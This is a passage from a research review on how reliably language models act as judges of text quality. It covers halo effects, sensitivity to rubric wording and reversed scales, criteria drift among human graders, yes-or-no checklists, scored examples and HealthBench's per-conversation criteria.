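Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, which seems right. The human raters' figures were between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges. With 11 judges and two people, the model's estimate of an essay's quality probably mostly reflects the judges' scores. A person who honestly rated an essay higher than the judges did would then seem to show a halo effect.

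There is thus no good evidence that current judges show a stronger halo effect than trained raters, but this does little to show that they measure each aspect separately. If human scores for fluency partly reflect accuracy, a judge could agree with them very well and still not measure fluency. A halo effect no worse than a person's is acceptable in a grade for the whole essay, but it is a problem when a researcher wants to know which aspect of a model's writing has improved.

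### Scoring one criterion at a time

Judges often score several criteria in a single response, so one score can easily influence the next. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges about each criterion separately, the median halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how much a verdict depends on the other criteria in the prompt. Qwen3-32B, an open model, judged answers from HealthBench against one criterion at a time, then against the whole list of up to ten. Individual verdicts agreed 89% of the time, but only 36% of answers had a complete match, since one changed verdict is enough to prevent it. Random variation can't explain the changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. On a different dataset, where the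 list had just three skills, only 41% of answers had a complete match.

The researchers also trained judges to give the same verdicts when scoring a full list of criteria as when scoring each criterion alone. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share of complete matches on a set of scientific questions rose from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, it stayed at 36%. This training can only make a judge agree with its own separate verdicts, which may be wrong.

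A separate prompt for each criterion is a sensible default, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this method partly to avoid halo effects. The judge then has to reread the text for every criterion, which takes more computation. Separating the criteria doesn't always change the conclusions, though. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria in isolation, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

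Using a separate prompt for each criterion prevents one score from influencing another, but a judge can still respond to the wrong property of the text. Introducing a factual contradiction lowered GPT-3.5's fluency scores by 2.80 points, even though fluency was the only criterion in the prompt.

### Judges from 2026

Hu and colleagues tested models that are now outdated as judges, and the size of the effects has very likely changed. Newer tests suggest that part of the problem remains. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) built a tool that applies both halves of the test to any judge, and tried it on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the results for conversations that the judges scored from 1 to 10. Each range covers the results with edits generated by two models.

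| Judge | Scores that changed after a harmless edit | Damage that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 63% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 65% to 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2% to 3% | 47% to 53% |

Gemma had the steadiest scores but missed the most damage, so a researcher who tested only for stability would have picked the weakest judge. On maths problems, where the judges decided whether an answer and its reasoning were correct, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the known results 96% to 98% of the time. They still detected only 41% to 68% of the damage.

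These detection rates are rough. Another language model, rather than a person, checked that each edit made the text worse, so some of the edits counted as missed may have been harmless. Changing the model that generated the edits changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average. On the conversations, any fall in the score counted as a detection, so some detections may have been due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are also cheaper and weaker than the strongest models available.

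Even strong models' judgments depend on the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed widely when Valjakka and colleagues gave them a short definition of hallucination, but they behaved more alike with a more structured prompt. The same change made Llama 3 8B, a small open model, miss more hallucinations. A prompt that helps a strong judge apply a criterion as intended may therefore not help a weak one.

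Hassell and colleagues tested overall verdicts, so their results don't show whether a factual error still lowers a current judge's fluency score. A fairly small experiment could test this. Hu and colleagues' full experiment covered about 1.5 million combinations of text and definition, mostly because it had 80 definitions. A new judge would need to give only 7,600 scores to cover 100 of their texts, all 18 kinds of damage, and one definition each for fluency, coherence, faithfulness and grammaticality. Human raters should score some of the same versions, one at a time and on the same scale, so that the judge's unwanted drops in score can be compared with theirs.

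## How changing a definition changes the scores

Researchers can change the definition while keeping the text fixed, instead of damaging the text as in a perturbation test. Only some changes to the definition should alter the scores. The table starts from an invented fluency instruction, "Deduct points for grammatical errors".

| Change | New instruction | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|---|
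| **Rewording** | "Lower the score for mistakes in grammar" | Keep all its scores |
| **Added detail** | "Deduct points for grammatical errors, including sentence fragments" | Change scores only in cases that the old instruction left unclear, here texts with fragments |
| **Different meaning, same name** | "Deduct points for anything that makes the reader slow down" | Change scores wherever the two meanings conflict |
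| **Reversal** | "Award points for grammatical errors" | Give the opposite verdict |

Added detail can turn into a different meaning. For a set of English learners' essays, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave each trait a criterion sentence that labels the top level "native-like facility". The original rubric used that phrase only for the best overall score, so a judge could reasonably become stricter about every trait. (People also revise their criteria while they are grading, which is a separate problem.)

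### Rewording

A judge may give different scores on two runs of the same prompt, so some scores will change after a rewording even if the wording has no effect. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions, names this as one of the main difficulties in measuring sensitivity to wording.

One solution is to run the original prompt twice and use the result as a baseline. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this with seven judges. They kept the description of each score level and reversed only the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A score of s on the reversed five-point scale is equivalent to 6 − s on the normal one. Their measure is

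Δ = A_floor − A_flip

A_floor is the share of texts that get the same score on two runs with the normal scale. A_flip is the share that get the same score with the normal and reversed scales, after converting the scores to the same scale. The table shows results for four of the judges on SummEval.

| Judge | Same score on a repeat run | Same score after renumbering | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
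| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Gemma almost always gives the same scores when a run is repeated, so most of its score changes must come from the numbering. Most of GPT-5.4's changes are ordinary variation between runs. Without the repeat run, the two judges would look equally robust. Δ exceeded 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset.

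The SummEval test covered coherence, consistency and relevance but not fluency. A scale on which 1 is the best score is also unusual, and people might make mistakes with it too, so an ordinary paraphrase may have much less effect. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each text in both directions and averaging the results. This takes a second pass but didn't reduce the judges' agreement with people.

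In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary changes. They used three versions of each rubric: the original, one that listed the score levels in the opposite order, and a paraphrase. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, they compared their own method, RULERS, with four others on essays, summaries and descriptions of data. In RULERS, a language model converts the rubric into a checklist once, and the judge then applies that checklist to every text, with quotations as evidence. A final step uses up to 200 human-scored texts to adjust the judge's scores to the human scale.

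RULERS agreed with human scores about equally well under all three versions. Methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric tended to shift more, though the difference was smaller where the rubric was short and simple.

However, the paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the definitions as well as the wording. In the researchers' example, the lowest level of clarity changes from an explanation that is "confusing and impossible to follow" to writing that is "incoherent and completely lacks readability". An argument can be impossible to follow even if each sentence is readable, so a careful judge might give such a text different scores under the two versions. A judge's scores could also change while its rate of agreement with people stayed the same, because it could make errors on different texts under each version.

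Fixing the checklist also hides some of the variation. Hong and colleagues converted their summary rubric into a checklist three times. Each checklist had 20 items, but the number of items that called for a quotation from a single sentence varied widely, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2. RULERS is stable partly because it makes this conversion only once. Using one checklist helps when comparing texts within a study, but two teams that start from the same rubric could end up with different checklists.

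*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* limits its tests to typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, on the grounds that rephrasing whole sentences or reordering a rubric effectively creates a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks. This is good practical advice, since a judge that passed its checks with one prompt may fail them with another. But two instructions with the same meaning define the same criterion. If they produce different scores, someone who reads only "fluency: 4.2" can't tell which instruction the judge had.

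### Added detail

Early experiments suggested that detailed definitions make little difference. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested judges on eight datasets covering 34 criteria. The judges received either a request to rate quality in general, the name of a criterion, or a full rubric with a definition and a description of each score. In the full rubric for the "logicality" of a story, 1 meant a story full of absurdities and 5 meant one that completely fits common sense. The table shows correlations with human scores.

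| | General quality | Name only | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, all criteria | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 8B, all criteria | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium, all criteria | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Fluency, average of the judges | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| *TheNextChapter*, a set of stories, average of the judges | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |

Neither the name nor the definition mattered for fluency. A score based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, did better without any instructions, with a correlation of 0.430 with human fluency ratings. The full rubric helped much more with stories, whose criteria are less familiar.

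The correlation with human scores can stay flat even when individual scores change, because a rubric could move half of them closer to the human scores and half further away. These averages therefore can't show whether the extra detail changed scores only in the unclear cases, as it should.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found a larger effect from removing criteria from the prompt. The study used BIGGEN-Bench, a set of varied tasks with handwritten criteria, and normally gave the judge a reference answer along with the criteria. The first two columns of figures are correlations with human scores, and the last is GPT-4o's alpha across five runs.

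| The prompt included | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o's agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.908 |
| Model answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 | 0.909 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 | 0.921 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.896 |

When GPT-4o explained each score before giving it, removing the criteria made its scores match people's less closely but barely changed its agreement with itself across repeat runs. A researcher who checked only repeat runs wouldn't have noticed that anything was missing. When GPT-4o gave only a number, removing the criteria also lowered its self-agreement, from 0.912 to 0.818.

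The criteria mattered about twice as much when the judge had no reference answer, probably because a good answer conveys some of the same information. Descriptions of scores 1 and 5 alone worked about as well as descriptions of all five scores.

The two studies measured different things, which helps reconcile their results. Most judges can interpret "fluency" to some extent without a definition, but they can't infer criteria written for one particular task.

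In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added more context and three example essays with high, medium and low scores to rubrics for student essays. Only the judges received the edited rubrics, while the human raters had used the originals. The table shows Kendall correlations between the judge's scores and human scores for one essay topic. The judge scored each criterion in a separate prompt under both rubrics.

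| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama 3.1 70B, original | Llama 3.1 70B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The same edits brought GPT-4o closer to the human raters on sentence fluency and moved Llama slightly further away. Llama with the original rubric did about as well as GPT-4o with the edited one. A definition that works well for one judge may therefore need different wording, or no extra detail, for another.

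It's also unclear whether GPT-4o improved because the example essays clarified the criterion or because the human scores that came with them showed how the raters used the scale. On a second task, which tested whether responses followed instructions, the examples didn't match the questions under evaluation, and GPT-4o's correlation hardly changed (0.464 to 0.471).

### A different meaning under the same name

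Hu and colleagues' five levels of detail were all meant to describe the same property, and so were the edits above. To find out whether a judge follows the definition or just relies on the property's name, researchers need to give that name a different definition.

Donati and colleagues came fairly close to testing how a changed definition affects scores. They wrote their own definitions of SummEval's four aspects and of a fifth, ordering, and gave them to a range of models. Their definition of fluency requires stylistic smoothness as well as correct grammar. However, their prompts also contained scored examples. For the four SummEval aspects, these examples came from SummEval, whose raters had followed its original definitions rather than the new ones.

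One expert annotated the test set, which had only 50 summaries of Italian news articles. Most judges gave higher scores than the expert, particularly for fluency and coherence. The abstract reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, but the highest in the results table is 0.28, and most are close to zero. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Some of the judges agreed with one another much more than with the expert. GPT-4.1's scores correlated at 0.81 with GPT-4o's, but the two models' correlations with the expert's scores were only 0.10 and 0.06. Because there was only one expert, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from that person's reading of the definitions. The researchers also didn't score the same summaries under two competing definitions, so the experiment can't show whether the new definitions had any effect.

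The essay data contain an accidental test of this kind. Two rubrics both measure essay quality, but one includes "conventions" and the other tells raters to ignore them. On the topic in the table above, human scores under the two rubrics had a correlation of 0.591, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.756, or 0.839 with the edited rubric. The human correlation is probably lower partly because different people applied each rubric. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the judge converged on one consistent understanding of essay quality. That is useful if both rubrics are supposed to measure the same thing, but a problem if the difference between them matters.

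Judges can also apply a rule that isn't in the rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines cases in which each of two responses is better on some criteria and the rubric doesn't settle which criteria matter more. Neither response should win, but judges often picked one. In all 577 cases where a judge made the same unsupported choice after the responses were reordered, it picked the response that met more criteria, although the test had banned that rule.

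A more direct test would put the name and the definition in conflict. Suppose a prompt asks for "fluency" but defines it as agreement with the source article. For the two damaged library summaries from the previous section, the scores would show which one the judge followed:

| | Bad grammar, correct facts | Good grammar, wrong fact |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the definition | 5 | 2 |
| Judge follows the name | 2 | 5 |

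A third prompt could put the same definition under a neutral label, such as "Criterion X", to show how well the judge applies it without a familiar name interfering. Researchers could then try definitions that conflict more subtly, such as the three published definitions of fluency that produced different rankings of the stilted, misspelled and repetitive texts.

### Reversing the criterion

Reversing a definition should be the easiest change for a judge to detect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using one set of responses from Gemma 7B and another from Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B wrote reversed versions of the criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now well out of date.

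| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite verdicts | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Some of the repeated "violated" verdicts may be correct. If the original criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a response that discusses only diet violates both. The verdict has to change only if the reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original, such as "doesn't advise the patient to see a doctor".

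A response can't satisfy both a criterion and its opposite, so a judge that applied both correctly would almost never answer "satisfied" twice. This judge did so for 8 of Gemma's responses and 31 of Llama's, close to the 7 and 29 or so expected if its two verdicts were unrelated. The flip rates are also almost exactly what unrelated verdicts would produce. These totals therefore show no sign that the judge took the reversal into account, although differences in the quality of the responses could hide a weak effect.

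The judge's verdicts weren't much more sensitive to changes in the text. In a second experiment, Mistral wrote one response to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it. The judge accepted 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. It accepted only the satisfying response in 37.7% of the pairs and only the violating one in 17.8%. Results from a judge this weak are poor evidence of how current models handle definitions.

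Newer models can still misjudge criteria that contain a negation. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but its final output was "true", meaning that the criterion was met. GPT-6 Luna gave no explanation, so its error may have had another cause.

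### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If several judges disagree about a text, the definition may be ambiguous. Han and Kim tested whether researchers can find and repair the ambiguous parts without any new human ratings. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure was:

1. **Split the rubric.** Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, divided each definition into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were, which made 75 clauses across three datasets.
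2. **Find the disputes.** The judges gave a verdict on every clause for a fifth of the texts, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
3. **Rewrite the most disputed clauses.** The editor saw the texts that had divided the judges, along with their reasons, and rewrote each clause once. It could change up to five clauses per definition, but never more than half. Some clauses also gained examples of texts that clearly passed or failed.
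4. **Score the remaining texts** under the old and new definitions.

The researchers had also planned to use ordinary programs for simple checks, such as detecting repeated phrases, but the editor found no clause that suited the available checks.

Almost any edit might help if it adds examples, so the editor rewrote 23 disputed clauses for the main test and, as a control, rewrote 23 others in the same way, chosen at random from those the procedure hadn't selected. Testing both sets of edits, three other versions of the rubrics and the original took 129,770 requests to the judges. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

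The table shows the differences, with 95% confidence intervals for the comparisons with the original. Human agreement is a Kendall correlation for SummEval, an F1 score for HealthBench and a Spearman correlation for USR, a set of chatbot conversations.

| Dataset | Alpha among judges, against the original | Alpha among judges, against the control | Human agreement, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
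| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the rewritten clauses clearly made the judges agree more, and the control edits didn't, so disagreement between judges was a useful guide to which clauses they read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. The confidence interval allows for a small gain or a slightly larger loss, and the researchers didn't test whether the two versions were equivalent.

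The other two datasets showed no effect that met the researchers' standards. On USR, alpha rose by less than their minimum of 0.05. Neither that rise nor the fall in human agreement on HealthBench was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The edits affected only 15% of the HealthBench cases, so even a real improvement would have been hard to detect. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several criteria.

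On all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly less when the disputed clauses were rewritten than when the control clauses were. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and each could be due to chance. These results do not support the idea that resolving disputes between judges makes them agree more with people.

With the clearer definitions, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed their scores less often on repeat runs of SummEval, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed theirs slightly more often. Three of the five judges came from the same family as the model that edited the definitions, which might have favoured wordings that those three interpret the same way.

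### Agreement on the wrong reading

Judges can agree more without matching people better because an ambiguous clause has several readings, and the judges' disagreement doesn't reveal which one the human raters had in mind. SummEval's definition of fluency, for example, doesn't mention repetition. Its experts gave the repetitive palace guard summary an average of 1.7. Suppose that three of five judges count repetition against fluency and two don't, and that an editor then settles the question one way or the other:

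| Definition | Judges' scores | Average | Distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on repetition | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| "Repetition lowers fluency" | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| "Repetition doesn't affect fluency" | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The judges agree perfectly with each other under both rewritten definitions, but one definition moves their scores closer to the experts' and the other moves them further away. An editor who has seen only the judges' scores and reasons has to guess which definition is closer to the experts' view. Over many clauses, good and bad guesses could cancel out, which would fit the SummEval result.

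In this way, readers can come to apply a definition more alike (sense b) without the score following the intended property any better (sense c). Agreement with human scores is an imperfect test of (c), however. If the editor decides that repetition doesn't matter, a judge that gives the palace guard summary a 5 is applying the new definition correctly and is wrong only about what SummEval's experts meant. A perturbation test using the new definition would show whether the scores follow the property it describes.

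Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find the ambiguous clauses, then resolving them with the original instructions or a small set of human ratings. This seems sensible when the aim is to reproduce existing ratings. For a new evaluation, researchers can decide for themselves whether repetition counts, as long as they publish the decision.

### When the name outweighs the definition

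Giving judges a full definition of fluency made almost no difference to how well their scores matched people's, but reversing the numbers on a scale changed many of GPT-4o mini's scores. Part of the contrast comes from the measures, since a correlation can stay the same while individual scores change. Both results are also consistent with judges relying on what words and numbers usually mean. "Fluency" has a familiar meaning, so a conventional definition adds little. A high number usually means "good", so reversing the scale makes mistakes more likely. "True" usually means that a response did well, which may be why Claude Haiku 4.5 got the negated criterion wrong.

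If so, definitions should matter most when a criterion's name has no familiar meaning, as with BIGGEN-Bench's task-specific criteria. They are most likely to fail when they give a familiar name an unusual meaning, because the judge then has to override the usual meaning.

Definitions can still change verdicts on familiar aspects if they include a rule for particular cases. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, o1 accepted far fewer of the contextually ambiguous statements when its prompt included examples and ruled out extra information. A judge can also apply a rule like "Ignore an unfinished last sentence" to a specific text, whereas "the sentences should be well written" mostly restates the aspect's name.

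Researchers can make the remaining problems less likely by following the conventions of giving better texts higher scores and stating criteria in positive form. If they give a criterion an unusual meaning, they should probably give it an unusual name too, because Hu and colleagues' definitions affected GPT-3.5's scores mainly when the names were unfamiliar. A judge asked to grade "support from the source" is less likely to check whether a summary contradicts itself than one asked to grade "consistency".

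## Whether criteria can be settled before grading begins

Most of the experiments so far took a written definition as given and tested how well judges applied it. A sceptic could object that for open-ended text, nobody can write an adequate definition in the first place. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reliable judging needs a fixed criterion.
2. A criterion is fixed only if graders can state in advance what satisfies it.
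3. With open-ended text, graders find out what they want by reading the texts.
4. So the judging of open-ended text can't be reliable.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The third premise has the most direct evidence, while the first two are easier to attack.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professional developers set up an automatic evaluation. A language model had gone through 100 tweets, listed up to three well-known people or things from each, and described them in a sentence. The developers used a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. They worked for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud.

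In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with the rule that every item on the list must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to "most" after seeing how much the outputs varied. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Although people need criteria to grade outputs, they also have to grade outputs to work out what their criteria are.

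Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) reported similar results in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of eight practitioners at a large technology company. Participants had to choose the best model for writing news headlines, and the tool required them to describe a good headline before seeing any. One participant struggled because of this requirement, and participants said they needed several rounds to get their criteria right.

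This is good evidence that people's first criteria are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that criteria never settle, because the sessions were short and neither study measured whether later criteria produced more agreement than early ones. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep coming.

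Some of the drift also looks more like lowering the standard than discovering it. A developer who changes "every" to "most" in a criterion may have accepted what the model could do. With a better model, the same person might have kept the stricter rule, which would make comparing the two models unfair.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) extends the idea to scientists who rated research ideas in two waves. Both waves included the same control ideas, so a scientist who rated one differently the second time had probably changed standards. If a scientist's rating of a control idea fell from 6 to 5, the researchers corrected for the change by adding a point to that scientist's other second-wave ratings. This correction works when people become stricter or more lenient overall, but not when they start to value different things. The drift could also have come from the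 passage of time alone, rather than from reading new ideas in between.

Reliable scores only require a criterion to be fixed before the final grading. The sceptic's argument applies if the criterion must be fixed before anyone has read a text, which drift makes hard. A team can read 50 texts, revise its definition, freeze it and then grade everything from the start. Teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme after seeing common errors. If new texts later expose a gap, the team can publish a second version and regrade. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool built around this kind of revision, with feedback on the rubric as well as on the text.

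Graders may not need a general definition of a quality, even if some qualities can't be defined however many texts people have read. They can also specify a criterion with a checklist, scored examples, or separate criteria for each question.

### Yes-or-no checklists

A checklist replaces "How fluent is this text?" with many smaller questions. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such criteria "atomic" because the judge decides only whether each one is met, not to what degree.

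In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built checklists for SummEval's four aspects. For fluency, they wrote questions on formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. GPT-4o then added variations and more specific questions, and removed any that were redundant or belonged to another aspect. This left 35 questions. A summary's fluency score is the share of these answered "yes", so 28 out of 35 gives 0.8.

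Twelve judges, all from 2024 or earlier, scored the summaries with these checklists and with G-Eval's ordinary prompts. The table shows the alpha among the twelve and their average rank correlation with the experts.

| Aspect | Alpha among judges, G-Eval | Alpha among judges, checklist | Correlation with experts, G-Eval | Correlation with experts, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
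| Consistency | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Checklists clearly helped with fluency and coherence. On relevance, the judges agreed with each other far more, but matched the experts no better than before. Rewriting disputed clauses had a similar effect in Han and Kim's experiment.

The rise in alpha is probably exaggerated. Lee and colleagues seem to have calculated it from the answers to individual questions, so it goes up when the judges agree that almost every summary passes one question and that many fail another. Converting G-Eval's scores to yes or no raised its average alpha only from 0.09 to about 0.11, but the conversion doesn't remove the checklist's advantage.

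The improvement in fluency also came from the better summaries. On summaries the experts scored below 3, the checklist matched their scores less well than G-Eval did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts cared more about readability than strict grammar, despite their instructions. If so, the checklist followed the written definition more closely than the experts did.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a new checklist for each request, with items such as whether a letter has about 250 words. When judges chose the better of two responses, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts varied. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges chose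 between responses, but in none when they scored single responses.

When a checklist moved a small judge's scores away from people's, the researchers looked for the items responsible. About 40% of the items in such checklists lowered agreement with human scores on their own. Yet the researchers considered more than 85% of a sample of these harmful items usable, and 77% of those matched criteria that people had written. A sensible question can therefore lower agreement. Perhaps people who give one overall score don't weigh everything they would put on a list.

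Checklists leave out matters of degree. If the first half of a long text is clear and the second half is muddled, "Is the text clear?" has no good answer, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Checklists also miss any fault that nobody anticipated.

### Five checks for fluency

Suppose a team replaces "fluent" with five questions:

1. Does every word have the correct spelling?
2. Is every sentence grammatical?
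3. Is every sentence complete?
4. Does the text avoid needless repetition?
5. Can a reader understand each sentence the first time?

Here is an invented text that passes all five:

The museum opens at nine. Tickets cost ten euros, but children under six enter free. The café sells soup. Dogs must wait outside.

It gets 5 out of 5 but reads badly. "However", "furthermore" and "consequently" suggest connections that don't exist, and the subject changes with every sentence. This version gets only 4 out of 5, because of a typo, but most people would probably prefer it:

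> The museum opens at nine, and tickets cost ten euros. Children under six get in free, but dogs have to wait outide.

The team could add a sixth question about connecting words. A writer could then delete those words from the first text, pass all six checks, and still have a list of facts that doesn't flow. Each new question deals with the fault that prompted it, which is a small-scale example of criteria drift.

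Whether the checklist has failed depends on how fluency is defined. SummEval defines it as the quality of individual sentences, and each of these sentences is fine, so 5 out of 5 is correct and the problem belongs under coherence. If fluency means how well a text flows, as it does for Howcroft and colleagues, the checklist leaves out the main thing it should measure.

Real essays can show the same pattern. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates specialising in Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by language models and six by school students on 16 criteria. They gave the models' essays full marks for spelling and related conventions in all 72 ratings, and for register in 70. But the students' essays averaged 3.89 for natural Korean phrasing, while the four models' averages ranged from 2.22 to 3.06.

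The sample was small, the models are outdated, and the readers recorded a guess about who had written each essay while they scored it. The models scored close to the maximum on the formal criteria. The students did better on natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on that criterion, with an intraclass correlation of 0.23 even for the average of all three readers.

### Scored examples

Someone who can't define natural phrasing may still recognise it. They can give a judge a few scored texts from which to infer the standard, instead of writing a definition.

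*Learning to judge* tests this with five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges applied criteria that people had written for four datasets, with and without scored examples in the prompt. The table shows the average correlation with human scores.

| Texts | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (USR) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Responses to instructions (HelpSteer2) | 0.48 | 0.56 |
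| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With examples, the correlation rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset and fell in six. The gains were modest, but the examples changed many individual scores. On SummEval, one judge's scores with and without examples agreed only 37% of the time, yet its correlation with the experts rose from just 0.38 to 0.40.

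Examples leave out the reason for a score. If "The dog ran. The dog sat. The dog ate." gets a 2 for fluency, the fault could be the repetition or the short sentences, and two judges could learn different rules from it. An example also reflects whatever standard the rater used that day. The developer who marked outputs as bad for the sake of consistency would have given a judge examples with grades the developer didn't believe.

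Testing a judge on new texts can show what it has learned. In a user study for *Evalet* (2025), participants repaired a judge's criteria by adding examples and rewriting descriptions. The researchers then applied the repaired criteria to other outputs that the judge had misjudged in the same way. A judge that has only learned to recognise the examples should fail this test.

### Criteria for a single question

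HealthBench relies on physicians knowing what a good answer to a particular question should contain, even though they may be unable to define good medical advice in general. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and the grader decides whether the response meets the criterion. For a question about sudden chest pain, a physician might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning.

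Settling criteria before grading begins takes a great deal of expert work. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Specific health criteria can bring scores much closer to those of experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) organises yes-or-no criteria for health assistants in a tree and compares the resulting scores with those from a set of general principles already in commercial use. The intraclass correlation with six experts rose from 0.29 with the general principles to 0.88 with the tree, and Cohen's kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.79. The comparison can't separate the effect of more specific content from that of the yes-or-no format.

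HealthBench's own judge, GPT-4.1, does less well, scoring 0.709 against physicians' verdicts (the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met"). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. Borgohain and Mariathas note that the judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another (55% to 75% of the time).

However, these figures cover only the 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* also used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written answers to health questions, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were each specific to one conversation. The best evidence about the reliability of HealthBench's grading therefore doesn't cover these conversation-specific criteria, which are what make HealthBench distinctive.

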